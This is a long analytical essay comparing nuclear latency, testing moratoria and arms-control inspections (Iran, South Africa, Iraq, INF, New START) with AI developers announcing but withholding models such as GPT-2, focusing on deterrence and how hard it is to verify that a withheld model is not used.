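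As its other defences weakened, Iran made fewer nuclear threats and quietly did more research that would help it build a weapon. American and Israeli intelligence detected the work, which became a major reason for Israel's attack in June 2025. The United States joined in and bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the two countries began a much larger war that killed Khamenei and many of Iran's senior military leaders, as Azodi recounts in *Why Didn’t US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate in the Face of War?*

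Brewer concludes that greater nuclear capability left Iran less secure. The case is a problem for Fuhrmann's theory because Iran arguably met all three of his conditions: it could make fissile material, its survival was at stake and it had not decided to build a bomb. Brewer argues that when a state is this close to a weapon, its enemies may no longer care whether its leader has formally decided to build one. Mehta and Whitlark's warning looks better in hindsight, although it concerned Iran while it was still bound by the deal.

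The attacks had causes besides latency. Israel accepted more risk after October 2023, and it had already destroyed much of Iran's ability to retaliate by other means. The Biden administration urged Israel not to hit nuclear sites in 2024, but the Trump administration approved an attack the following year. Japan has been latent for decades, and no one has bombed its plants. A state seems to be most at risk when it is visibly close to a capability that enemies fear but is unable to protect it. A state racing for advanced AI could be in that position too.

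The bombing also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). RUSI's *Will Iran Get the Bomb?* argues that the 2025 attacks gave Iran more reason than ever to seek a weapon.

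### Deterrence by the ability to rebuild

Some writers have proposed replacing nuclear arsenals with latency. In *The Abolition* (1984), the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell suggested that nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to make new ones. An aggressor would know that its victim could rearm and strike back, so it would have no reason to attack. With no warheads ready to fire, an accident or false alarm could not start a nuclear war. Michael Mazarr developed the idea in the 1990s as "virtual nuclear arsenals".

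The economist Thomas Schelling had already identified the main weakness in 1962. In a crisis, each side would fear that the other was about to rearm. The first to finish could attack or threaten its rival before the rival caught up, so each would have a reason to start early, or to go to war at once to stop the other from rearming. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz made a similar objection to virtual arsenals in 1997.

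If two states can build a bomb equally fast and one starts in secret, it will have the only bomb for as long as the other takes to notice and start building too. Speeding up building on both sides doesn't shorten this monopoly. Suppose each state needs 30 days, and the second notices and starts ten days after the first. The first state will have the only bomb for ten days. If each needs only five days, the first state finishes before its rival notices anything, and still has the only bomb for ten days.

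Schell's proposal therefore depends heavily on inspection. It would also need factories that could survive a first attack, since a state that can't rebuild its weapons can't retaliate. Fuhrmann points out that the proposal has never been tested directly, because the nuclear powers have never all dismantled their weapons while keeping the ability to rebuild them.

### How a reserved model differs

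A latent state still has to build its weapon, which takes at least weeks and often much longer. A developer with a finished model could give customers access within hours, if it had enough computing power ready. That speed makes its threat to respond stronger. Fuhrmann argues that delay weakens latent deterrence because the attacker may overlook a distant punishment, discount it or prevent it.

For example, suppose an attacker would gain 5 from its attack and lose 10 if the victim retaliated. If the victim has only a 50% chance of finishing its bomb, and the attacker discounts the delayed loss by 20%, the expected loss is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4. This is less than the gain, so the attack is still worthwhile. If retaliation is certain and immediate, the attacker loses the full 10 and the attack is not worthwhile. A rival considering whether to deploy first against a developer with a finished model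 is in a situation closer to the second case.

The same readiness makes it harder for rivals to believe that a developer will hold back a finished model. They know that the developer gives up revenue and faster research every day it waits. A state that could build nuclear weapons has good reasons to wait even if nobody is watching, because building them is expensive and can bring sanctions.

The greatest difference is warning time. The 2015 deal was designed to give governments a year to react, but a finished model would give them almost no time. If the holder secretly began using it for research, the holder would keep its advantage at least until someone found out, as in Schelling's race. Inspectors would have few preparations to observe, so they would have to detect the use itself.

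The closest AI equivalent of Japan is a developer that has the chips, data and staff to train a much stronger model but hasn't done so. Training would take long enough to give rivals some chance to notice. The developer's threat would be weaker than that of a developer with a finished model, but its promise to wait would be easier to believe.

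## Moratoria on nuclear testing

Nuclear-armed states have sometimes declared moratoria on the test explosions they used to develop new weapons, while remaining able to resume testing. The first moratorium began in 1958 and collapsed within three years. Those that began in the early 1990s have largely held, although the United States and Russia have both recently threatened to end theirs.

Designers can't be sure that a new type of weapon works until they explode one, so a state that stops testing slows its own progress and falls behind if a rival carries on.

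### The moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began the first moratorium through separate public statements, without a treaty. The Soviet Union declared a halt on 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest series of tests so far. The United States and Britain kept testing that summer. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". Moscow agreed to open talks on 31 October in its *Note of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the USSR* (1958).

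By then the Soviet Union was testing again. Its ambassador to the United Nations said it would continue until it had roughly matched the American and British tests of that year, according to Time magazine. Some Western experts thought the Soviets were testing because talks in Geneva that summer, where scientists from both sides discussed how to detect tests, had shown them how far behind they were. If so, talks meant to make a ban verifiable gave the weaker side a reason to keep testing.

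On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) protested in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet Union had continued testing after the negotiations opened. On a literal reading of his August offer, the United States was now free to test, but it held back. The Soviet Union stopped testing, and the moratorium took effect.

In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halt on testing to the end of the year. The Soviet Union replied with an open-ended promise not to test "if the Western Powers do not resume" (The Press, *Atom Tests*, 1959). Time pointed out that this left the United States to take the blame for resuming first.

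In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) announced on 29 December that the American commitment would lapse two days later. The United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would give notice before it did. For the next twenty months, the moratorium consisted of a conditional Soviet promise not to test and an American promise to give notice, and neither side had the right to inspect the other.

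### A third country's tests

France had joined neither the negotiations nor the halt. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and had carried out four tests there by 25 April 1961.

The Soviet promise did not specify whether France was one of the "Western Powers". France belonged to NATO, so on one reading the first French test released Moscow from its pledge. But in the same statement Moscow offered to sign a permanent ban with "the American and British Governments", which suggests that it meant only those two countries. Washington and London could not speak for Paris in any case. When they prepared a joint appeal to Moscow in September 1961, France dissociated itself from it, according to a document list in the State Department's *September 1961*.

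The French tests made it harder to say whether the Soviet promise still applied, but they did not automatically end the moratorium. The Soviet Union did not test for eighteen months after the first French explosion.

An AI developer would face the same difficulty in choosing which rivals' releases would free it to deploy. If it counts only two competitors, a third can release a comparable model and take the market while the developer is still bound to hold back. Counting any developer's release avoids this, but lets outsiders end the arrangement.

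### The Soviet resumption

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. It blamed the "threatening attitude" of the United States and its allies in the dispute over Berlin, according to Realtime1960s' *Soviets to Resume Nuclear Tests, Claim to Have "Super-Bomb"*. Its 1959 promise contained no condition about Berlin.

According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand, but so late that officials were still drafting a reply that evening. A week later, the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) judged that Soviet leaders had probably decided to resume testing in late July, after their engineers had spent many months preparing the test sites. Military leaders wanted tests for several purposes, most urgently defence against missiles. Earlier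 in the year, Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. By July or August that no longer looked likely, and they had to decide whether to resume testing without that excuse.

This finding is awkward for anyone who relies on a conditional promise. If the CIA was right, Moscow gave up little by keeping its promise as long as it expected the other side to release it.

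President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, but the United States was not ready to test in the atmosphere, where it needed to explode its largest weapons. In an address the following March, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), he said the Soviet Union had carried out more than 40 tests in two months, including one that he put at 58 megatons. By his count, 14 were of roughly a megaton or more, which brought the Soviet total in that range to 30. The United States had carried out 20 such tests before the moratorium, so the Soviet Union had gone from four behind to ten ahead.

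American atmospheric tests were to begin in late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet series started. Kennedy did not think the Soviet Union had gained overall superiority. He was more worried about the next Soviet series, because Soviet laboratories now had enough data for two or three years of analysis.

The Soviet preparations did not break the pledge, which covered only explosions. The United States could have prepared too, but Kennedy said it had not kept itself fully ready because leading scientists would not concentrate on an experiment that might never happen, and large laboratories could not stay alert while waiting for another country to break an agreement. His administration had studied staying ready and "found it impossible of execution". He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

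Less than a year later, Kennedy did suspend underground tests in Nevada during negotiations. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963), he said the United States was keeping its "capability and readiness to resume" at any time. Staying ready during this pause was probably more realistic than staying ready for years, because the test teams had been working until it began.

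The negotiators had long disagreed about inspection. The Soviet Union held that instruments outside a country's borders were enough to check a ban, while the United States and Britain wanted inspectors on the ground, as the diplomatic history association ADST (2016) recounts. The treaty the three signed on 5 August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, while still allowing underground tests.

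### Gorbachev's unmatched halt

In April 1985 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop all testing from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. A private statement suggested that it would cancel the halt unless the United States joined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. The United States kept testing, but Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, extended the halt several times before his country resumed testing in February 1987.

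The Reagan administration had little confidence in Soviet promises. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes how disputes over alleged Soviet cheating had held up US Senate approval of an earlier treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, which helped settle the argument about how to estimate yields.

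Gorbachev's halt stopped Soviet tests for more than eighteen months but did not change American behaviour. It may have improved the atmosphere for later talks, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes in Soviet policy during those years.

### The halts of the 1990s

The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, and Gorbachev declared another moratorium a year later. This time the United States followed. Congress voted to suspend testing in 1992, and the last American test took place that September.

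China continued testing until July 1996. Its designers wanted to finish testing a smaller, lighter warhead that would fit on a road-mobile missile, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*. France, which had paused its testing, held a final series in 1995 and 1996. Neither the United States nor Russia treated these tests as a reason to resume its own, so they did less damage to the moratoria than a third country's tests might have done in 1960.

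The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in September 1996. It prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small, but it is still not in force. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) explains that 44 listed states must ratify it first. Of these, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in effect, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

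In practice, each nuclear-armed state still observes its own moratorium. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then stopped. The last full-scale test was North Korea's in 2017, and by February 2026 the world had gone longer without one than at any time since 1945, the nuclear weapons expert Ankit Panda told NPR (2026).

### Why the later halts lasted

Monitoring is much better than it was in 1958. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of stations that listen for vibrations in the ground, sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive material. The network detected all six North Korean tests. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) says the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

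Better instruments would not have saved the first moratorium, because the Soviet Union publicly announced that it was resuming tests, and its 58-megaton bomb would have been noticed without a seismometer. Monitoring can reassure a government that its rivals aren't cheating, but a moratorium also requires that government to prefer a mutual halt to open testing.

By the early 1990s, the largest nuclear powers had good reasons to prefer a moratorium on testing. The Cold War was over, and new types of warhead were much less urgent. The countries with the most testing experience also had a lead to protect. The United States had carried out more than half of the roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions in history, while the Union of Concerned Scientists counts 715 Russian tests and 45 Chinese. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports a consensus among the specialists he consulted that if the United States resumed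 testing, others would follow and get a chance to catch up.

Countries that are behind have the opposite incentive. The Soviet Union in 1958 and China in 1996 kept testing after their rivals had offered to stop or already stopped. An AI company in second place might likewise insist on finishing its next model before accepting a freeze.

The third reason is that weapons laboratories found other ways to look after their weapons. In the United States, the stockpile stewardship programme uses computer simulations, powerful lasers and records from past tests to judge whether ageing warheads still work. Scientists also carry out subcritical experiments, in which they shock plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty permits these experiments. In the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) note that the US Department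 of Energy tests weapons "all the time in lots of different ways".

Without these programmes, American governments would have had to choose between testing and losing confidence in their arsenal. The programmes probably also made the halt easier to accept for weapons scientists, the people most likely to oppose it, because they kept their jobs and budgets.

### Are weapons laboratories like internal use?

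In December 1959, Eisenhower said the United States would refrain from nuclear explosions but continue weapons research and "laboratory-type experimentation". An AI developer does something similar when it withholds a model from customers but keeps using it for research.

A state that observes a testing moratorium and a developer that holds back an AI system both give up a visible act while continuing related work in private. That work also solves much of Kennedy's standby problem, because it gives skilled people something useful to do and keeps them in practice. In both cases, rivals worry about where the permitted work stops. The United States has accused Russia of experiments that release a small amount of nuclear energy, which would violate the treaty's zero limit.

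But a test ban removes a step that progress in weapons depended on. Kennedy complained in 1962 that American scientists had analysed the data from their 1958 atmospheric tests so thoroughly that they could learn nothing more from it. Simulation has improved enormously since then, but a government would still take a serious risk by relying on a radically new warhead without testing it.

A promise not to release an AI model does not remove such a step, because the developer can still use the model to build a better one. A closer equivalent of a test ban would restrict new training runs or prohibit using a withheld model for AI research, as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period does briefly. The long duration of the test moratoria is therefore weak evidence that a promise covering only external release would slow anyone down.

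### Threats to resume since 2023

Russia's parliament withdrew the country's ratification of the CTBT in October 2023, though Russia remains a signatory. Officials presented the withdrawal as a response to America's failure to ratify, and warned that Russia was ready to test if the United States did. This position is a conditional promise, much like the Soviet one of 1959, except that it now depends on the actions of one country.

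On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear at first whether he meant explosions or missile tests. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, said the phrase meant the United States would no longer compete on an uneven playing field, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Yeaw accused Russia and China of secret tests.

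In the most specific accusation, the US government says China carried out a small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020 and hid it by decoupling. The American nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026), explains that in an ordinary underground test the device sits close against the rock, which carries the shock to distant sensors. In a decoupled test, it explodes inside a large chamber that muffles the signal.

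Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, explains how much this could hide. A 2012 report by the US National Academies found that it could reduce an explosion's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in rock, with a record of 70 in salt. China's known tests at Lop Nur were in rock, so a 300-ton explosion there would look like one of about 7.5 to 15 tons, far below the size that the worldwide network can reliably identify.

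The evidence from outside the US government is inconclusive. The treaty's monitors recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, and Floyd (2026) said that this data alone could not establish their cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal that either an explosion or an earthquake could have produced. Satellite images did not settle the question either, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing.

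On-site inspections might have helped, but the treaty allows them only once it enters into force. Yeaw also complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site, according to the Star Tribune.

Very small tests are hard to detect, but they are less useful. The National Academies report judged that explosions under 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield designs. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, a country could start to improve more advanced designs. In the compliance condition, *q* and *g* both fall as the test gets smaller, which may be why undetectable cheating has not destroyed the moratorium. Covert use of an AI model may differ, because a few months of hidden research could be both hard to detect and extremely valuable.

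The accusation still matters a great deal because it could trigger nuclear tests. Washington's stated condition for testing is that others test, and it says they already have. Moscow's condition is that Washington tests. If the United States tested because of evidence that nobody else could confirm, its own test would be visible to everyone, and Russia could test in response.

In November 2025 WTMA carried a report of new tunnels and vertical shafts at Lop Nur, which would be consistent with readiness for underground tests. Preparing to test is not a violation, just as it was not in 1961, but commercial satellites now make it much harder to keep such work secret for many months.

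The United States had still not carried out a nuclear explosion by October 2026. That month, Daryl Kimball argued in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that a US test would probably lead other countries to test. He proposed that nuclear-armed states agree on voluntary checks at their former test sites while they wait for the treaty to enter into force. Arms control groups had recommended such checks in 2005, but some governments called them premature. China and the United States have since begun to discuss visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026).

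## What arms inspectors could confirm and what they missed

Since the late 1980s, inspectors have watched countries destroy missiles, traced the uranium from dismantled bombs and searched for weapons that no longer existed. They did best where a government wanted to give up its weapons and let them watch. No inspector has had the job of confirming that a nuclear power was leaving its stored warheads untouched, the task most like checking that advanced AI is being held in reserve.

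### South Africa's dismantled bombs

By 1989 South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs and made the uranium core for a seventh. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered engineers to take them apart. By September 1991 they had melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the country's atomic energy corporation. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and then declared a large stock of this uranium to the IAEA without saying where it came from, which the rules did not require.

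De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993. A week earlier he had ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished the day before his speech, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The inspectors he invited therefore never saw a bomb or most of the technical papers. They did have log books showing how engineers had built each weapon, handwritten lists of dismantled parts, and some damaged components with matching identification numbers.

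The inspectors focused on the uranium, because a hidden bomb would have needed some. They compared the amount of uranium-235 that went into the pilot enrichment plant with the amount that came out. The figures did not balance at first, but after the team went through thousands of operating records, the gap shrank to the normal uncertainty for such data. The plant's capacity was also consistent with the amount of highly enriched uranium South Africa had declared.

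South Africa let the inspectors visit every site they asked to see. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who investigated the bombs for the IAEA, says that limits on questions about foreign suppliers and about the military systems that would have delivered the bombs did not hinder the investigation. Within six months, the inspectors knew what had happened to the weapons. The agency finished checking South Africa's original declaration in 1995, but it took until 2010 to formally conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

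Inspectors took seventeen years to reach that conclusion, although conditions were about as favourable as they could hope for. The programme was small, the government cooperated and they could weigh the product.

### Iraq's unrecorded destruction

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to eliminate its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. The Arms Control Association recounts that economic sanctions would stay until Iraq complied. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, took charge, and the IAEA handled the nuclear side. UNSCOM thought the work might take as little as 90 days.

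Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and concealed 85 more. It declared no biological weapons, although it had some. In March 1992 it told UNSCOM that it had secretly destroyed the undeclared weapons the previous summer. Iraq later admitted that it had kept no written or visual records because it had not expected to have to prove the destruction. According to UNSCOM's account, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq said, for example, that it had destroyed 15 missile warheads at a site called Nibai on 9 July 1991, and produced a document to support this. Aerial photographs from that day showed no warheads there. Iraq also gave a false date for the destruction of some launchers and, until 1997, coached its witnesses to support it.

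According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM could not account for about 550 shells and bombs filled with mustard gas and 16,000 empty ones, mainly because of this unsupervised destruction. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion settled most of the question. Its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* (2004) judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that it had made more. Iraq still had people who knew how to make the weapons, and the report judged that it could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months.

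The nuclear inspectors had come close to an answer before the war. Kelley, who twice served as a director of the IAEA's inspections in Iraq, says they had thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme. In early 2003 they copied the hard drives of trading companies in Baghdad and left a sealed duplicate with the Iraqi authorities, so that neither side could alter the evidence unnoticed. The files showed that the aluminium tubes Washington had linked to uranium enrichment were for rockets. According to Kelley, the United States kept pressing the inspectors to say publicly that issues remained unsettled, which suggests that better evidence does little to sway a government that has already made up its mind.

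Iraq obstructed inspectors for years even though it had little left to hide. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that its leaders were trapped by their earlier lies, because both admitting more and continuing to deny everything made sanctions unlikely to end. Saddam Hussein told officials in August 1995 to cooperate fully, but they kept behaving for a time as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*.

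### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives another reason, which is that Saddam feared the inspectors would help his enemies kill or overthrow him. The United States was trying to organise a coup at the time, and the CIA had people in the inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had hidden the weapons also ran his personal security. Kelley supports part of this account, writing that UNSCOM ruined its reputation by letting some missile inspectors plant sensing devices unrelated to their mandate.

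An arms control agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but inspection also reveals other secrets. If it reveals too much, the inspecting side may gain more by exploiting those secrets than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman think this problem explains much of the history of arms control.

In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon while another monitors it. Let *λ* be the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, and *τ* the chance that monitors notice work that has not succeeded yet. *S* is what the two sides together gain from the deal, which is also the most the cheater can lose if it collapses. *B* is the benefit of having the weapon rather than being punished, and *k* is the cost of the work. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, monitoring can deter cheating if

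[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λB* − *k*.

The left side is the chance that the cheating is discovered, multiplied by the resulting loss. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose *S* is 10, *B* is 50 and *k* is 1. If *λ* is 0.1, the expected gain is 4, and monitors need at least a one in three chance of noticing unfinished work. If *λ* rises to 0.2, the expected gain is 9 and the required chance is 87.5%. Others therefore have to watch a state more closely if it could finish a weapon faster.

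The need for secrecy limits how high *τ* can be. If inspections that catch more than half of secret work would expose too much, the two states can reach a deal when *λ* is 0.1 but not when it is 0.2. Coe and Vaynman find that without this limit, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because factories for civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers. Checking those limits would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how short of supplies its forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

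The model assumes that enough access can make detection certain. This is reasonable for battleships but doubtful for a small laboratory or a computer file that someone can copy. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could report only whether a state was complying and keep everything else confidential. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, which would be difficult after UNSCOM.

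### Missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles had launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not track them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. It later decided it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories.

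The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to a narrower arrangement that let American inspectors stay permanently outside one Soviet missile factory, at Votkinsk, and check what came out. Their equipment could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet inspectors had a similar post in Utah.

Each government declared how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors counted them, then watched crews burn, crush or blow them up. By June 1991, three years after the treaty took effect, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, or 2,692 in all.

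Inspectors verified the destruction of the old missiles and stayed until 2001 to check that neither side was making more. In 2014, thirteen years after inspections ended, the United States accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile that the treaty banned. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

The treaty also did not cover the nuclear warheads. Each side could remove them and the guidance systems before the inspectors watched the rest of each missile being burned.

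### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 convention that banned biological weapons has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Inspectors in Iraq also uncovered most of that country's biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

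American and British experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme the following year, when the convention had been in force for seventeen years. A later agreement on mutual visits broke down, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to American or British experts. Outsiders still cannot be confident that all the work stopped.

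Inspections might not have caught the programme earlier, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the convention, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the inspections would have been too weak to deter cheating and too intrusive to be safe.

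### Why nobody inspected stored warheads

The strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are the most relevant record for holding AI in reserve, because both countries kept thousands of finished weapons out of use. SALT I, signed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. START I, signed in 1991, counted each missile as carrying a set number of warheads for its type. New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design.

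None of these treaties limited warheads in storage or gave inspectors a way to count them. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Over 3,000 on each side were therefore outside the limit, although these include retired warheads and short-range weapons.

One reason is secrecy. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to let the agency check nuclear material from the two countries' weapons. Engineers built "information barriers", machines that would measure an object and report a result without showing the measurements. Kelley says the two governments might have accepted the loopholes with each other, but thought it too risky to let inspectors from other countries learn about bomb designs. They declared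 the initiative a success but never put it into practice. Inspecting complete warheads would have raised the same fear.

Warheads are also much easier to hide than missile silos or submarines. Counting the warheads in a declared bunker can't show that no others are stored elsewhere, so a reliable total would require searches of many sensitive military sites. The two presidents agreed in 1997 to negotiate measures covering warhead stocks in a further treaty, START III, but the negotiations never began.

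The two governments also had little reason to push for such checks. Both wanted spare warheads in case a weapon developed a fault or relations got worse, and a stored warhead posed little immediate danger until crews loaded it onto a missile or bomber. The treaties' limits on missiles and bombers made a build-up slower and easier to notice. The closest equivalent for a withheld AI model would be a limit on the computers available to run it.

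### After New START

On-site inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Moscow had offered to keep to the main limits for another year if Washington did the same. The United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have ended in August.

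The stored warheads then became a source of suspicion. In July, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva said the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and bombers (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*, reporting for Russian state media). This is Moscow's description of American policy, and without inspections the two sides have a harder time reassuring each other.

On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning Trump said China had offered to stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. China has just over 600 warheads, so it has little reason to accept a limit while the other two keep large reserves.

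### From easiest to hardest to verify

Destruction is the easiest of these to verify, provided that inspectors know how many weapons there were and can watch them being destroyed. INF inspectors confirmed the elimination of 2,692 missiles within three years. Iraq also destroyed weapons, but it did so without outside observers and tried unsuccessfully for twelve years to prove it.

The next easiest thing to confirm is that a country isn't producing a weapon, at least when production requires a large and distinctive factory. Inspectors can watch the exits of a missile plant or measure the output of an enrichment plant. Biological weapons are much harder to inspect for, because a factory that makes them can look like an ordinary drug factory.

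Confirming that a country has no banned weapons is harder still, because they could be anywhere. In South Africa, inspectors could at least calculate how much uranium the country had ever enriched and ask where all of it was. Inspectors could make no such calculation for Iraq's missing shells.

It is usually hardest to verify that a government isn't using something it is allowed to keep, because finding it doesn't prove a violation. A large nuclear explosion is easy to detect, but quiet work inside a closed building can go unnoticed.

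South Africa is a partial exception. It kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium after giving up its bombs, and the IAEA has been able to verify that the material remained in peaceful use. Inspectors can weigh uranium, so they can detect when some is missing. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who found the original still locked away could not rule out that a copy was running elsewhere.

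## AI capabilities announced but withheld

AI companies have been announcing capabilities while withholding them since at least 2019. The best-known cases are OpenAI's text generator GPT-2, Anthropic's hacking-capable model Claude Mythos Preview, and the cryptographic weaknesses that the two companies disclosed together in December 2026. In each case, the companies involved publicly described roughly what they had and restricted who could use it, but they were not waiting for a rival to deploy.

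### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word of a text, using about eight million web pages, and the model could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI published a paper, some samples and the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters, or weights. It withheld three larger versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, as well as the training data and training code. OpenAI said it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations.

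OpenAI then released the larger versions in stages, with the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model on 5 November. In the meantime, it shared the withheld versions with a few outside research groups, which studied whether readers believed the models' text and whether software could detect it.

Others built comparable models before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had trained a copy of that version and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His copy was much weaker than the original. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released a 1.5-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as OpenAI's. They had rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description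 and adapted code that another group had published, and they estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI said that month that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

OpenAI ended the hold based on its own judgement of the risk. In November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on without other checks.

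The absence of misuse is hard to interpret, because the delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI had listed several factors in its May decision, including the likelihood that others would replicate and publish the model, so competitors affected the timing, but OpenAI never promised to wait for them.

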